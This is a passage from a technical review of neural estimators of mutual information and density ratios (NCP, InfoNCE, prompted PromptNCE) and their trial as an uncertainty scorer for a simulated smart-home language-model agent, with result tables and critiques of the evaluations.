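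A model that keeps too few terms can give negative ratios, which are impossible. Suppose three equally common prompts each have their own action, so r is 3 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest. The full expansion has two terms, both with σ = 1. In one valid choice of the first term, u is 1.22, −1.22 and 0 for the three prompts, and v has the same values for their actions. Keeping only that term gives the first prompt a ratio of 2.5 with its own action and −0.5 with the second action. The third prompt gets a ratio of 1 with every action, as if it had no effect. Ramos and colleagues correct estimated cumulative distributions by fitting the closest curve that rises from 0 to 1. This makes the estimate a valid distribution, but it can't restore the dependence that the missing terms would have captured.

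### What the guarantees cover

For a set of prompts A and a set of actions B, Kostic and colleagues prove that leaving out all terms after the first d changes the probability of B given A by at most

σ_(d+1) × √(P(B)/P(A))

In the earlier example, garden requests make up 5% of all requests and the sprinkler has a base rate of 2%. If the first omitted singular value is 0.01, the error is at most 0.006, which is small compared with the true probability of 0.3. For a single prompt that makes up one in a million requests, the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

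Their main theorem adds the errors from training and from finite data, and multiplies them by the same square root of P(B)/P(A). The finite-data error is of order √(d/n) for n pairs. With 20,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the theorem also requires both sets to have a probability of at least 4.4%, so it doesn't apply to the sprinkler until there are about 96,000 pairs. Kostic and colleagues relate the weakness for rare prompts to a known result that, without further assumptions, useful guarantees are impossible at a single point of a continuous distribution. The theorem therefore applies to groups of prompts, but an agent has to act on a single prompt.

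### Tests on numerical data

Kostic and colleagues compared NCP with ten other methods on six synthetic problems with known answers. They measured the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions, averaged over 19 input values and ten repetitions. The table gives this error for whitened NCP and for the best competing method on each problem.

| Problem | NCP, 100,000 pairs | Best rival | NCP, 10,000 pairs | Best rival |
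|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with Gaussian noise | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Quadratic with growing noise | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Time series with jumps | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Skewed distribution | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Mixture of five Gaussians | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Twenty inputs, 17 irrelevant | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.176 | 0.065 |

Kostic and colleagues count four wins, a tie and a close second place for NCP with 100,000 pairs. Two of the wins are by 0.001, which is within the variation between repetitions, so the clear advantages are on the time series and the skewed distribution. But no rival did well on every problem. Normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution into a complicated one, came first on the linear problem but had an error of 0.143 on the time series. With 10,000 pairs, NCP had nearly three times the error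 of the best method on the problem with irrelevant inputs. Kostic and colleagues say it seems to need at least about 10,000 samples to start outperforming other methods.

NCP's 90% intervals contained 88% of 200 test points from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Intervals from normalizing flows contained 99%, and those from a version of conformal prediction, which sets intervals using held-out errors, contained 79%. On 10,000 records of student performance, NCP's intervals covered 91.0% with an average width of 0.38. Another conformal method, built on a random forest, covered 90.0% with a width of 0.41.

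### Later versions

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the need for data. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues, 2025) builds known symmetries into the networks. In a test on a walking robot, its method was the only one whose 90% intervals for the robot's energy and work covered both a strong disturbance and the recovery from it.

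*Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (Chemlal, Germain and colleagues, 2026) shares the features u and v among related problems. Its experiments use 100 generated problems from each of four families, with 400 observations per problem. Sharing the features reduced NCP's error by 8% to 53%. When trained on each problem separately, NCP did worse than a locally weighted average, a method from 1964, on three of the four families and tied with it on the fourth.

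Ramos and colleagues replace the neural networks with regression trees. On a smooth synthetic problem, their method had an error of 0.126, statistically tied with the 0.115 of an older form of density-ratio fitting that uses Gaussian kernels. On a problem where 17 of the 20 inputs were irrelevant, their method's error was 0.19 and the older method's was 0.71. A kernel version of canonical correlation analysis, which also estimates singular functions, had an error of 0.67 on that problem. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the trees, which can ignore irrelevant inputs, than from the expansion. On 3,013 records of glass compositions, their model explained 81% of the variance in refractive index on held-out glasses. It did best with 20 terms, the most they tried, and needed 14 to capture 90% of the dependence it found, even though the output was a single number.

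### What free text would require

The applications in these papers involve molecules, robots, plasma, glass and student records, not the outputs of language models. Text would first need an embedding, a list of numbers from which the networks can compute u and v. General-purpose embeddings are often similar for sentences on the same subject. If "turn the sprinkler on" and "turn the sprinkler off" have nearly the same embedding, they will tend to get nearly the same ratio for every prompt.

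The method also needs a reference distribution over outputs, because the base rates and means in the formula come from a sample of outputs. Most long answers would appear in that sample once or not at all. The formula gives a probability of exactly zero to any set of answers that contains no sampled output, whatever the prompt. Someone would have to define broader events, such as "the answer names Canberra", and decide which sampled outputs belong to each. *One Operator for Many Densities* (Tsimpos, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) studies a single operator that would condition any joint density without retraining, but the operator takes that density as its input, and the joint density of prompts and free text is unknown.

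The number of terms also limits how large the estimated ratio can be. Each squared singular value is at most 1, so an expansion with d terms can't give an average ratio above 1 + d over true pairs. If 10,000 equally common prompts each have their own answer, the true ratio is 10,000 for every prompt and its answer. Kostic and colleagues typically use 100 or 500 terms, and 500 terms can give an average of at most 501.

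An agent that chooses from a short, fixed list of commands avoids most of these problems. With 20 commands, the expansion has at most 19 terms, and each command can appear many times in the training data. But an ordinary classifier with one output per command could also estimate p(a|x) directly, and counting how often each command appears would give the base rates, so there would be less reason to use NCP.

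## Tests in which the true dependence is known

Nobody knows the true ratio between a real request and a real action, so researchers can't check an estimate directly. They instead test estimators on generated data, where a formula gives the correct value, and on questions that many people have answered, where the share of people who gave each answer serves as the truth.

### Correlated Gaussians

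In 2020, Tsai and colleagues ran a standard test in which x and a are each a list of 20 normally distributed numbers. Each number in x has a correlation ρ with the number in the same position in a, and is independent of all the others. One position contributes −½ log(1 − ρ²) to the MI, and independent contributions add up, so

MI = −10 log(1 − ρ²)

Another version of the test cubes every number in a. Cubing is reversible, so it changes neither the MI nor the ratio r of any pair, but it gives the network very different data to learn from.

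Training lasted 20,000 steps, with batches of 128 pairs. The true MI started at 2 nats and rose by 2 every 4,000 steps up to 10, which required raising ρ from 0.43 to 0.80. The methods all used the same small network and training settings. They differed only in the training objective and the formula that turns the network's scores into an estimate of MI. Some use the value of a lower bound on MI as the estimate, and others use a plug-in estimate, the average of log r̂ over true pairs.

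In the table, bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true MI, and variance is how much the estimates fluctuate during training.

| Training objective | Formula for MI | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | InfoNCE bound | high | lowest |
| Donsker–Varadhan (MINE) | same bound | high | high |
| Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | same bound | high | high |
| Jensen–Shannon | Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound | high | high |
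| Jensen–Shannon (SMILE) | capped Donsker–Varadhan bound | low | moderate |
| Jensen–Shannon | plug-in | low | moderate |
| Density matching | plug-in | low | moderate |
| Probabilistic classifier | plug-in | low | low |
| Density-ratio fitting | plug-in | low | low |

For every method except InfoNCE, both bias and variance grew as the true mutual information rose. The three Jensen–Shannon methods share a training objective, but only the one that uses the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound did badly, so the problem comes from the bound rather than from what the network learned.

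### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), works like a multiple-choice question. The network receives one prompt and N actions. One of the actions came with the prompt, and the other N − 1 are random draws from all actions. The network gives each action a positive score f, and the action's share of the total score is the network's probability that it is the true one. The estimate of MI is

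log N + E[log(f_true / Σf)]

A share is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the estimate can't exceed log N. Even a network that always picks the true action with complete certainty has only distinguished it from N − 1 others. For a batch of 64, the maximum estimate is ln 64, about 4.2 nats. For the batches of 128 in the Gaussian test, it is 4.85 nats, which is below the true MI at three of the five levels. An estimate of 10 nats would need at least 22,000 actions per question.

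The estimate also falls short below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a tighter limit, which in nats is

MI − log[(e^MI − 1)/N + 1]

For N = 128, the estimate is at most 3.65 nats when the true mutual information is 4 nats, and at most 4.58 nats when it is 6.

InfoNCE has another defect that matters more for judging a single action. Multiplying all the scores for one prompt by ten leaves every share unchanged, so training determines r only up to a factor that may differ between prompts. The scores can rank the candidate actions for one request, but they can't show whether the request made an action more or less likely than usual. A fixed threshold on the scores would also mean something different for each request.

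Ryu and colleagues fix this with InfoNCE-anchor, which adds a "none of these" option with a constant score of 1 and sometimes gives the network only random actions. Suppose the candidates for the garden request are the sprinkler, with a ratio of 15, and the light, with a ratio of 1.2. The correct shares are 87% for the sprinkler, 7% for the light and 6% for "none of these". Multiplying both candidates' scores by ten would cut the "none of these" share to 0.6%, which no longer matches how often that option is right. A single candidate with ratio r gets a share of r/(r + 1), the same as in the probabilistic classifier.

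### Noise that grows with MI

The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound has no ceiling, but it includes an average over shuffled pairs. When the network's scores are perfect, this is the average of r, which is exactly 1 for the full distribution. An average over n random pairs only approximates it, with a variance equal to the variance of r divided by n. The variance of r over shuffled pairs is the chi-square dependence, so

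Var_shuffled[r] = E_true[r] − 1 ≥ e^MI − 1

The inequality holds because the average of a positive quantity is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. For r over true pairs, that exponential is e^MI. The number of pairs must therefore grow at least as fast as e^MI to keep the noise constant.

In the Gaussian test, the number of shuffled pairs needed must grow even faster, because the average of the ratio r over true pairs is e^(2MI). For 128 independent shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of the average ratio is 0.65 when the MI is 2 nats and about 1,950 when it is 10, although the true average is 1 in both cases. A batch nearly always misses the few shuffled pairs with enormous ratios, so its average is usually far too low. The Donsker–Varadhan bound subtracts the logarithm of this average, so the resulting estimate is too high and can exceed the MI, even though the bound itself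 is a lower bound.

Plug-in estimates avoid the problem by averaging logarithms over true pairs. At a mutual information of 10 nats, the pointwise mutual information of true pairs has a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, so its average over 128 pairs has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 nats.

A formula gives the true PMI of each pair in this test, but Tsai and colleagues compared only the average estimate with the average true value, which is the MI. An estimator that gave every true pair a PMI of 10 would get the MI exactly right, even though the true values mostly lie between 3 and 17. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about scores for single actions than about MI.

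SMILE reduces the noise by capping e^f, where f is the network's score, before averaging. Its bias is low up to 10 nats, but not at higher values. *DEMI* (2020) trained SMILE on 20-dimensional Gaussians for 100,000 steps and found that it overestimated a mutual information of about 30 nats, with the error increasing as training continued. *DEMI*'s own method also ended up too high at 20 and 30 nats, but its estimates didn't diverge in the same way.

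### Limits that apply to every method

Some of the difficulty doesn't come from neural networks. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that if a lower bound on MI holds with high confidence for every distribution, its value can be at most on the order of ln n, where n is the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states a version for the average log ratio between any two distributions p and q, of which MI is a special case. If the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is at most log n with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

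To see why, suppose we replace a fraction 1/n of q with p. The ratio of p to the altered q can't exceed n, so its average logarithm is at most log n. But with probability at least 1/4, n draws from the altered q all come from the original part, and then nobody can tell from them that q has changed. A bound that is safe for the altered q must therefore rarely exceed log n for the original q too.

For 20,000 pairs, about as many as in the smart-home data, the limit of ln n is 9.9 nats. An agent that chooses among 20 commands stays well below this, because the MI can't exceed the logarithm of the number of commands, which is 3.0 nats. Free text can have a much higher MI. If 10,000 equally common prompts each have their own answer, the MI is 9.2 nats. Plug-in estimates can exceed ln n because they aren't guaranteed lower bounds, but this also means that a high estimate may be wrong.

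Even when the true mutual information (MI) is unknown, researchers can check whether estimates are consistent with each other. For example, two independent draws from the same distribution together have twice the MI of one draw. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) reports that estimators that learn a density ratio fail this check when the MI is large. Estimators that learn the distributions themselves failed other checks when the MI was small, such as the check that the estimate is zero for independent data.

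### Images and text

Gaussian data are much simpler than language. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) introduces a way to control the MI of real images and texts. For example, suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive and half are negative, and each review is paired at random with another that has the same verdict. The two reviews share only their verdict, so their MI is one bit. If the verdicts differ in 10% of pairs, the MI falls to 0.53 bits. Placing several independent pairs side by side raises it above one bit.

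Ryu and colleagues used this benchmark with 2 to 10 bits of MI (1.4 to 6.9 nats) and batches of 64. Their data were Gaussians, images of handwritten digits, and film reviews embedded by BERT, an early language model. InfoNCE-anchor came closest to the true MI on all three. The plug-in estimate with the classifier's objective was about as good on the Gaussians but worse on the digits and the reviews, so good results on Gaussians don't ensure good results on text. The classifier is the anchor method with one candidate, so they attribute the difference to the anchor method's larger number of candidates.

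Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, object that a test built from pairs with the same class is little harder than classification. An estimator could get the MI of the film reviews right by recognizing only the verdict. In a smart home, the right action may depend on a single word such as "off".

Their own tests use generated data and images, and no method did best in every test. On data with few dimensions, methods based on distances between neighbouring data points beat the neural networks that learn a ratio. The ratio methods stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the MI was low, but they couldn't estimate high values. Diffusion-based methods estimated high MI better, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate. Reversible transformations produced by neural networks made the task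 much harder for every method. In the simpler test of 2020, by contrast, Tsai and colleagues found that every method except MINE was less biased on the cubed data than on the plain Gaussians.

### Scores for individual pairs

A few tests check the estimates for individual pairs instead of an average. In 2020, Tsai and colleagues used two embeddings of each word, one learned from recorded speech and one from text. For each spoken word, each estimator scored the matching text embedding and four random ones. The probabilistic classifier ranked the matching one first in 96.2% of trials and density-ratio fitting did so in 92.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

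The sizes of the ratios are less credible. For the word "depths", the estimated PMI with its own text embedding was 15.2 nats, a ratio of about 4 million. The training data had one pair for each of roughly 33,000 words, so the true ratio for a matching pair is about 33,000. The classifier also gave 147 training words a negative PMI with their own text embeddings, including some that end in "ly" or "s". So a score can rank candidates very well even if its ratios are wrong by a factor of more than 100.

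Ryu and colleagues used estimated PMI to predict which proteins interact. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Kinases and their targets | Ligands and receptors |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE-anchor | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Classifier objective | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Density-ratio fitting | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The differences for kinases were smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08. All three methods separated interacting pairs from others fairly well, so the choice among them seems to matter less here than in the high-MI tests.

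### Prompting a language model for the probabilities

All of these estimators need training pairs. Woodrow and Piech instead prompted a language model for estimates of p(a|x) and p(a) and computed the PMI from them. They tested several ways of doing this on 500 pairs from each of three collections of human judgments.

In Words, people saw a cue word and gave the first word that came to mind, producing 10,469 different responses. In GoEmotions, three to five raters labeled each Reddit comment with emotions from a list of 28. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The share of people who gave response a to item x serves as the true p(a|x), and the response's share over all items serves as the true p(a). For example, 40% of raters chose sadness for the comment "That game hurt", and sadness has a base rate of 3.3%, so the ratio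 of p(a|x) to p(a) is about 12. The true values in GoEmotions are rough because each comment has so few raters.

Woodrow and Piech's contrastive prompt puts the InfoNCE question into words. It lists a cue word and five candidate responses, the target and four random ones, and the model divides its probability among them. The five probabilities must add up to 1, so if 10% of people give the target response and almost nobody gives the other four, a model that follows the instructions has to put nearly 100% on the target. PromptNCE, their main method, adds an OTHER option that covers every unlisted response, so the model can put 10% on the target and 90% on OTHER.

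Their comparison includes GEM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025. GEM measures how much one text raises the likelihood a language model assigns to the tokens of another, so it requires white-box access. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the human p(a|x), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The prompted methods used Claude Sonnet 4, and GEM used the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

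| Method | Words | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptNCE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Closed list, without OTHER | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Direct question about one response | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| GEM 70B | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| GEM 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

OTHER helps most when the list leaves out most of the possible responses. Five candidates make up 0.05% of the responses in Words and 18% of the emotions in GoEmotions. In ChaosNLI the list contains all three labels, so nothing is left for OTHER. When Woodrow and Piech lengthened the GoEmotions list from 5 to 20, the share the model gave to OTHER fell from 34% to 11%, and PromptNCE lost its advantage.

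The lead over GEM 70B is within the margin of error on Words and GoEmotions. It is large on ChaosNLI, but the two methods ran on different language models, so the better model may account for some of the lead. Still, on these datasets, a method that uses only text output matched one that uses token probabilities.

GEM did worse in a small study of 100 programming students. Woodrow and Piech compared a teacher's description of each student with a generic one. The teacher's description should be more strongly associated with the student's code. PromptNCE scored it higher in 88% of comparisons for code the teacher had seen, and in 73.5% for later code. GEM 8B did so in only 27% and 18%, so it usually favoured the generic description. Woodrow and Piech didn't report this test for the larger GEM.

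### Base rates as the bottleneck

PMI also requires the base rate in the particular study, which a language model can only guess. Woodrow and Piech's prompt for estimating this rate includes a few example pairs and response names. For Words, the prompt also includes typical ranges, such as 0.1% to 1% for very common responses. The next table gives rank correlations with the true PMI.

| Score | Words | GoEmotions | ChaosNLI |
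|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, no base rate | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE with the model's base rates | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE with true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | about the same |
| True base rates alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

On Words, PromptNCE scores 0.70 with the model's base rates and 0.88 with the true ones, so errors in the base rates account for most of its shortfall. These errors also hide its advantage in estimating p(a|x), since PromptNCE, the closed list and the direct question all score between 0.68 and 0.71 with the model's base rates.

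True base rates alone give 0.86 on Words, so the model's estimates of p(a|x) add only 0.02. On GoEmotions, these estimates make the ranking worse, from 0.77 with true base rates alone to 0.65 with both. One possible reason is that Woodrow and Piech replaced estimates of zero with one in a million. If the true probability is 1%, this lowers the PMI by 9 nats, more than most differences in base rate could offset. ChaosNLI is a better test of whether a score responds to the prompt, because base rates don't help there.

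Errors in scale matter as well as errors in order. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.1, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a base rate of 0.02. The ratios of probability to base rate are 4 and 5. If the model estimates the second response's probability as 0.05, it still ranks the two probabilities correctly, but the second ratio drops to 2.5 and the ranking by PMI reverses.

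Woodrow and Piech measured the effect of such errors with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls to convert estimated probabilities into true ones. They fitted it on 200 pairs and tested it on the other 500, using lists of up to 25 candidates. Recalibrating both probabilities raised PromptNCE's correlation with the true PMI from 0.47 to 0.67 on GoEmotions and from 0.69 to 0.76 on Words, and left it almost unchanged on ChaosNLI. On GoEmotions, supplying the true base rates in this version raised the correlation only to 0.55, so the scale of p(a|x) was the bigger problem there. They used the correction only to diagnose the errors, because it needs human data from the same collection.

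Woodrow and Piech also asked another model, GPT-5.2, the direct question about p(a|x) ten times for each of 50 word pairs. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data. Averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the human data only to 0.44, because the model was repeating the same mistakes. Its consistency was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

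### Association and correctness

An estimator could pass all of these tests and still detect no errors. For example, an agent might confuse two commands, turning on the heating when asked for cooling and the cooling when asked for heating. Swapping the two actions is reversible, like cubing the numbers in the Gaussian test, so the MI is the same as for an agent that gets both right. When asked for cooling, the confused agent has the same ratio for turning on the heating as the correct agent has for turning on the cooling. A perfect estimator trained on the confused agent's own actions would therefore give its wrong actions the same high scores as the correct agent's right ones.

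Training on human choices would reveal this particular mistake, because few people would pair a cooling request with the heating. But no response in Words is wrong, so a high correlation there is no evidence that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones.

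## A trial on a smart-home agent

Tsai and colleagues at Apple applied the point-wise dependency to a language-model agent that runs a simulated smart home, using human choices as training data. They posted the study as a preprint in February 2024. Its pages carry a footer from the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, but publication there is unconfirmed.

### Requests and annotated actions

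The data contain about 20,000 short requests, each annotated with the actions that suit it, 3.1 on average. Each action is a short text that names a device and a setting. For example, "Relaxing with a book" comes with "living room light: dim", "fireplace: low" and "reading lamp: on". The wording of actions varies between requests, with a "yard musicplayer" in one and an "outdoor speaker" in another.

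Tsai and colleagues split the requests at random in the ratio 10:1:2, or roughly 15,400 for training, 1,500 for setting the threshold and 3,100 for evaluation. As a result, the evaluation requests closely resemble the training ones. For instance, the data include both "relaxing with a book" and "a quiet evening with a book". The trial therefore tests new wordings of familiar situations more than new situations.

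### The agent and the scorer

The agent is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned on the training requests. In each fine-tuning example, the model is told that it is a home assistant, given a request and asked for the next action. The correct output is any one of the annotated actions, except that some examples list annotated actions already done, which no longer count as correct. This training lets the model continue its own list, so it generates all its candidate actions in one pass.

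A separate network scores the candidates. It runs the request through the original Mistral-7B, which turns the text into a sequence of vectors. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that reads a sequence in order, condenses these into one vector, which fully connected layers transform. The action goes through the same language model but has its own recurrent unit and fully connected layers. The inner product of the two final vectors is the score f, which the inverse formula of relative predictive coding converts into an estimate of r. Training took three passes over the data and adjusted only the recurrent units and fully connected layers.

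This design saves computation because it can reuse the request's vector for every candidate, and a designer could compute the vectors of common actions in advance. But the network never processes the request and the action together, so a word such as "off" can affect the score only if the final vector preserves its meaning.

### Scoring later steps

Tsai and colleagues score a second or third action by appending the actions already taken to the request and using the combined text as the prompt. For example, if the request is "water the plants" and the first action was "outdoor lights: on", the network scores "outdoor speaker: play laid-back music" against both. The training objective stays the same.

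The meaning of the score changes, however. Let h stand for the actions already taken. The ratio is now

r = p(a|x,h) / p(a) = [p(a|h) / p(a)] × [p(a|x,h) / p(a|h)]

The first bracket is how much the earlier actions alone raise the probability of the new one, and the second is what the request adds. Suppose the outdoor speaker has a base rate of 0.02, and its probability rises to 0.2 once the outdoor lights are on, whatever the request. Its ratio is then 10, although the request adds nothing. So an action at a later step can score high just because it fits the agent's earlier choices.

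One wrong choice by the agent can lead to another. If it has turned on the coffee maker for somebody who wants to sleep, turning on the kitchen light may become more plausible. Lin and colleagues point out that each step of an agent generally depends on its own previous outputs, so errors at different steps are correlated, and confidence that is calibrated for single steps is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed.

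The scorer is also not trained directly on when to stop. Every true pair includes a next action. Once all three annotated actions for "water the plants" are in the history, there is no fourth to pair with it, so the completed list never occurs as a prompt in training. The network has to generalize from unfinished lists to recognize that no more actions are needed.

### One request from start to finish

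In the preprint's sample dialogue, a user tells the agent, "I am exhausted today", and the agent generates seven candidate actions. Three are to dim the living-room light, play soft sounds, and play nature sounds in the living room. The other four are to close the blinds and turn on an air purifier, the coffee maker, and the kitchen light.

The scorer estimates r for each candidate, and the agent discards those below 1.627, a threshold Tsai and colleagues set with the calibration requests. The agent then asks the user to choose among the remaining three, listed with their scores: the dim living-room light (2.206), the soft sounds (1.928), and the dim living-room light again (1.837). The third entry is probably a misprint for another action, since the light occurs only once among the candidates and a fixed network can't give the same pair two scores.

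The user picks the soft sounds. The agent appends this choice to the request, generates new candidates and applies the same rule again, until no candidate passes the threshold. The smart home then executes the selected actions one by one. The final list is soft sounds, a warm living-room light, air conditioning at 20°C and an aroma diffuser. Only the soft sounds were among the first seven candidates, so generating new ones at each step changed the plan. Because nothing runs until the list is complete, the agent can't react if an action fails or has an unwanted effect.

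The agent asks the user to choose when several actions have high scores, but most requests have several suitable actions, and the user may want all of them. Someone who asks the home to water the plants may want the lights, the speaker and the sprinkler. If all three stay above the threshold until selected, the agent asks two questions and then selects the third action without asking. The scores can't distinguish this case from one where the user must choose between alternatives, such as a bright light and a dim one.

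### How the annotated actions scored

Before testing the agent, Tsai and colleagues looked at the scores of the annotated actions and found that their distribution looked similar for the training, calibration and evaluation requests. This is good evidence that the network did not simply memorize its training pairs, since memorization would have given the training actions much higher ratios than the others. The test is easier, though, because requests in different splits are similar.

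About 12% of the annotated actions, such as "electric kettle: on" for "a quiet evening with a book", had an estimated ratio below 1.21. Tsai and colleagues count these low scores as a success, because such actions depend only weakly on the request. But the filter also rejects suitable actions, since an action that suits almost any request has a ratio near 1, as does an unrelated one.

A few estimates were negative. Tsai and colleagues call this inevitable when a neural network estimates the ratio directly, although keeping the score within its valid range would prevent it.

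They plotted these distributions only for annotated actions. Also plotting the scores of shuffled pairs would have shown how far the two groups overlap, and checking that those scores average 1, as they should, would have been a simple test.

### Results

Tsai and colleagues evaluated the agent without users by comparing the actions it generated for each evaluation request with the annotated ones. Precision is the share of generated actions that match an annotated action. Recall is the share of annotated actions that the agent generated. They averaged each over all requests and combined the two averages into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

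The trial compared three ways of planning. In the first, the agent kept every candidate from its initial list that passed the threshold. In the other two, it built the plan step by step, choosing either a random candidate above the threshold or the one with the highest estimated ratio.

| Planning | Threshold for r | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0 | 0.083 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
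| All at once | 1.0 | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| All at once | 1.627 | 0.127 | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| Step by step, random choice | 1.0 | 0.126 | 0.193 | 0.152 |
| Step by step, highest score | 0 | 0.123 | 0.232 | 0.162 |
| Step by step, highest score | 1.0 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.164 |
| Step by step, highest score | 1.627 | 0.139 | 0.209 | 0.167 |

Two of the published F1 scores don't match the precision and recall listed beside them. At a threshold of 0, the F1 formula gives 0.123 rather than the published 0.127 for planning all at once, and 0.161 rather than 0.162 for planning step by step. Neither difference changes how the methods rank.

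Raising the threshold increased precision and reduced recall. Precision rose by about half when the agent planned all at once, from 0.083 to 0.127, but only from 0.123 to 0.139 when it planned step by step. One likely reason is that step-by-step planning already uses the scorer to pick the highest-scoring option at each step, so adding a threshold helps less.

We can also use the all-at-once figures to estimate roughly how well the scorer separates matching actions from others. With 3.1 annotated actions per request, a recall of 0.235 means about 0.73 matches, and a precision of 0.083 then implies a list of nearly nine actions. At a threshold of 1.627, the same calculation gives 0.52 matches among about four actions. The discarded actions therefore matched roughly 4% or 5% of the time, and the retained ones about 13%. Joining the points for the three thresholds with straight lines gives an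 AUROC of about 0.65. This figure is approximate because it treats averages over requests as pooled counts, but it suggests that the scorer is better than chance and far from perfect.

Comparing the random choice with the highest score is the cleanest test of the ranking, because the rest of the procedure is the same. Choosing the highest score raised precision from 0.126 to 0.134 and recall from 0.193 to 0.212. These gains are small, but they support Tsai and colleagues' conclusion that an action with a higher ratio is more likely to be a true one.

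The paper attributes the advantage of planning step by step to the extra information in the actions already taken. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that information, because the step-by-step agent also generates a new list of candidates at every step, which gives it more chances to produce a matching action. A comparison with an agent that generated several lists from the request alone, and used the same scorer to choose among them, would have shown how much the earlier actions contributed.

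The preprint gives no error bars. Assuming precision has a standard deviation of 0.2 across requests, its average over 3,100 requests would have a standard error of about 0.004. The gap of 0.026 between planning all at once and planning by highest score at a threshold of 1.0 would then be far too large to be chance. The gap of 0.008 between the random choice and the highest score could be chance, though the gap in recall is more than twice as large. This estimate doesn't include the variation from retraining the two networks.

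### Exact matching

The precision figures look very low. Even with the best method, about six in seven actions match no annotation. Much of this may come from how Tsai and colleagues counted matches. An action's text had to be identical to an annotated action, so "musicplayer: play soft sounds" did not match "musicplayer: play soft music". Each annotation also lists only a few of the suitable actions. Someone reading a book might like a diffuser as much as a fire, but the diffuser would count as an error. So the figures don't show how often the agent did something a user would dislike. They are more useful for comparing the methods.

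Exact matching can distort the comparison as well. An action with common wording, such as dimming the living-room light, is more likely to match an annotation word for word than one with unusual wording. An agent would get the most matches by choosing the actions most likely to be among the annotations, but r divides p(a|x) by the base rate, so it favours rarer actions. Ranking by p(a|x) might have done better on this test, and so might always choosing the most common actions. Without those two comparisons, the trial can't show whether dividing by the base rate helped.

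The trial also does not compare the method with token likelihood or agreement among repeated answers, the two kinds of measure it is meant to replace. Token likelihood would have been easy to include because Mistral-7B-Instruct is an open model and its probabilities were available, but Tsai and colleagues deliberately left them unused to imitate a proprietary model.

The study also did not test the agent's questions to users, although asking is central to the design. Tsai and colleagues planned a study in which people would select the actions, and a measure that would give credit for similar meaning. All the data also come from one synthetic home where mistakes do little harm. A lamp turned on by mistake is easy to switch off, but an agent that transfers money or deletes files needs a scorer that is reliable on rare, harmful actions, and average precision and recall are weak evidence of that.

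### A measure of the data, not the model

The scorer trains only on annotated requests and actions, never on the agent's outputs, although Tsai and colleagues present their method as uncertainty quantification for language models. If one agent proposed the sprinkler for a garden request 99% of the time and another proposed it 1% of the time, the scorer would give the sprinkler the same ratio in both cases, because the ratio depends only on the request and the action. Replacing the agent with a different model, or making its choices more random, would not change any of the scores.

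The score therefore measures how plausible a proposal is, not how uncertain the agent is. It does this by comparing the proposal with what annotators chose for similar requests, which is better for some purposes. For example, the agent that confuses heating with cooling could assign a high probability to its mistake and repeat it every time, so neither its probabilities nor its repeated answers would expose the error.

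However, the check in the trial is less independent than it could be. Tsai and colleagues trained the agent and the scorer on the same requests, and both use a version of Mistral-7B. Both networks can therefore learn the same errors from the annotations, and both may confuse different commands that Mistral-7B represents in nearly the same way.

The training data also contain few of the mistakes that the scorer has to catch. The unsuitable pairs come from shuffling, which mostly produces obvious mismatches, such as a sprinkler for someone who is hungry. A fine-tuned agent makes subtler errors, such as a kitchen light for someone who is exhausted. Training the scorer on the agent's own rejected proposals would add these subtler errors to the data, but the score would no longer estimate the ratio r, because the denominator of r requires actions drawn at their base rates.

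A high score can also mean something different once the agent is running. The scorer was trained on histories of actions that annotators chose, but in use the history contains the agent's own selections, most of which don't exactly match any annotation. Some differ only in harmless details of wording, but others are real errors, and the scorer was not trained on histories that contain them.

### "Black-box", "single inference" and "non-parametric"

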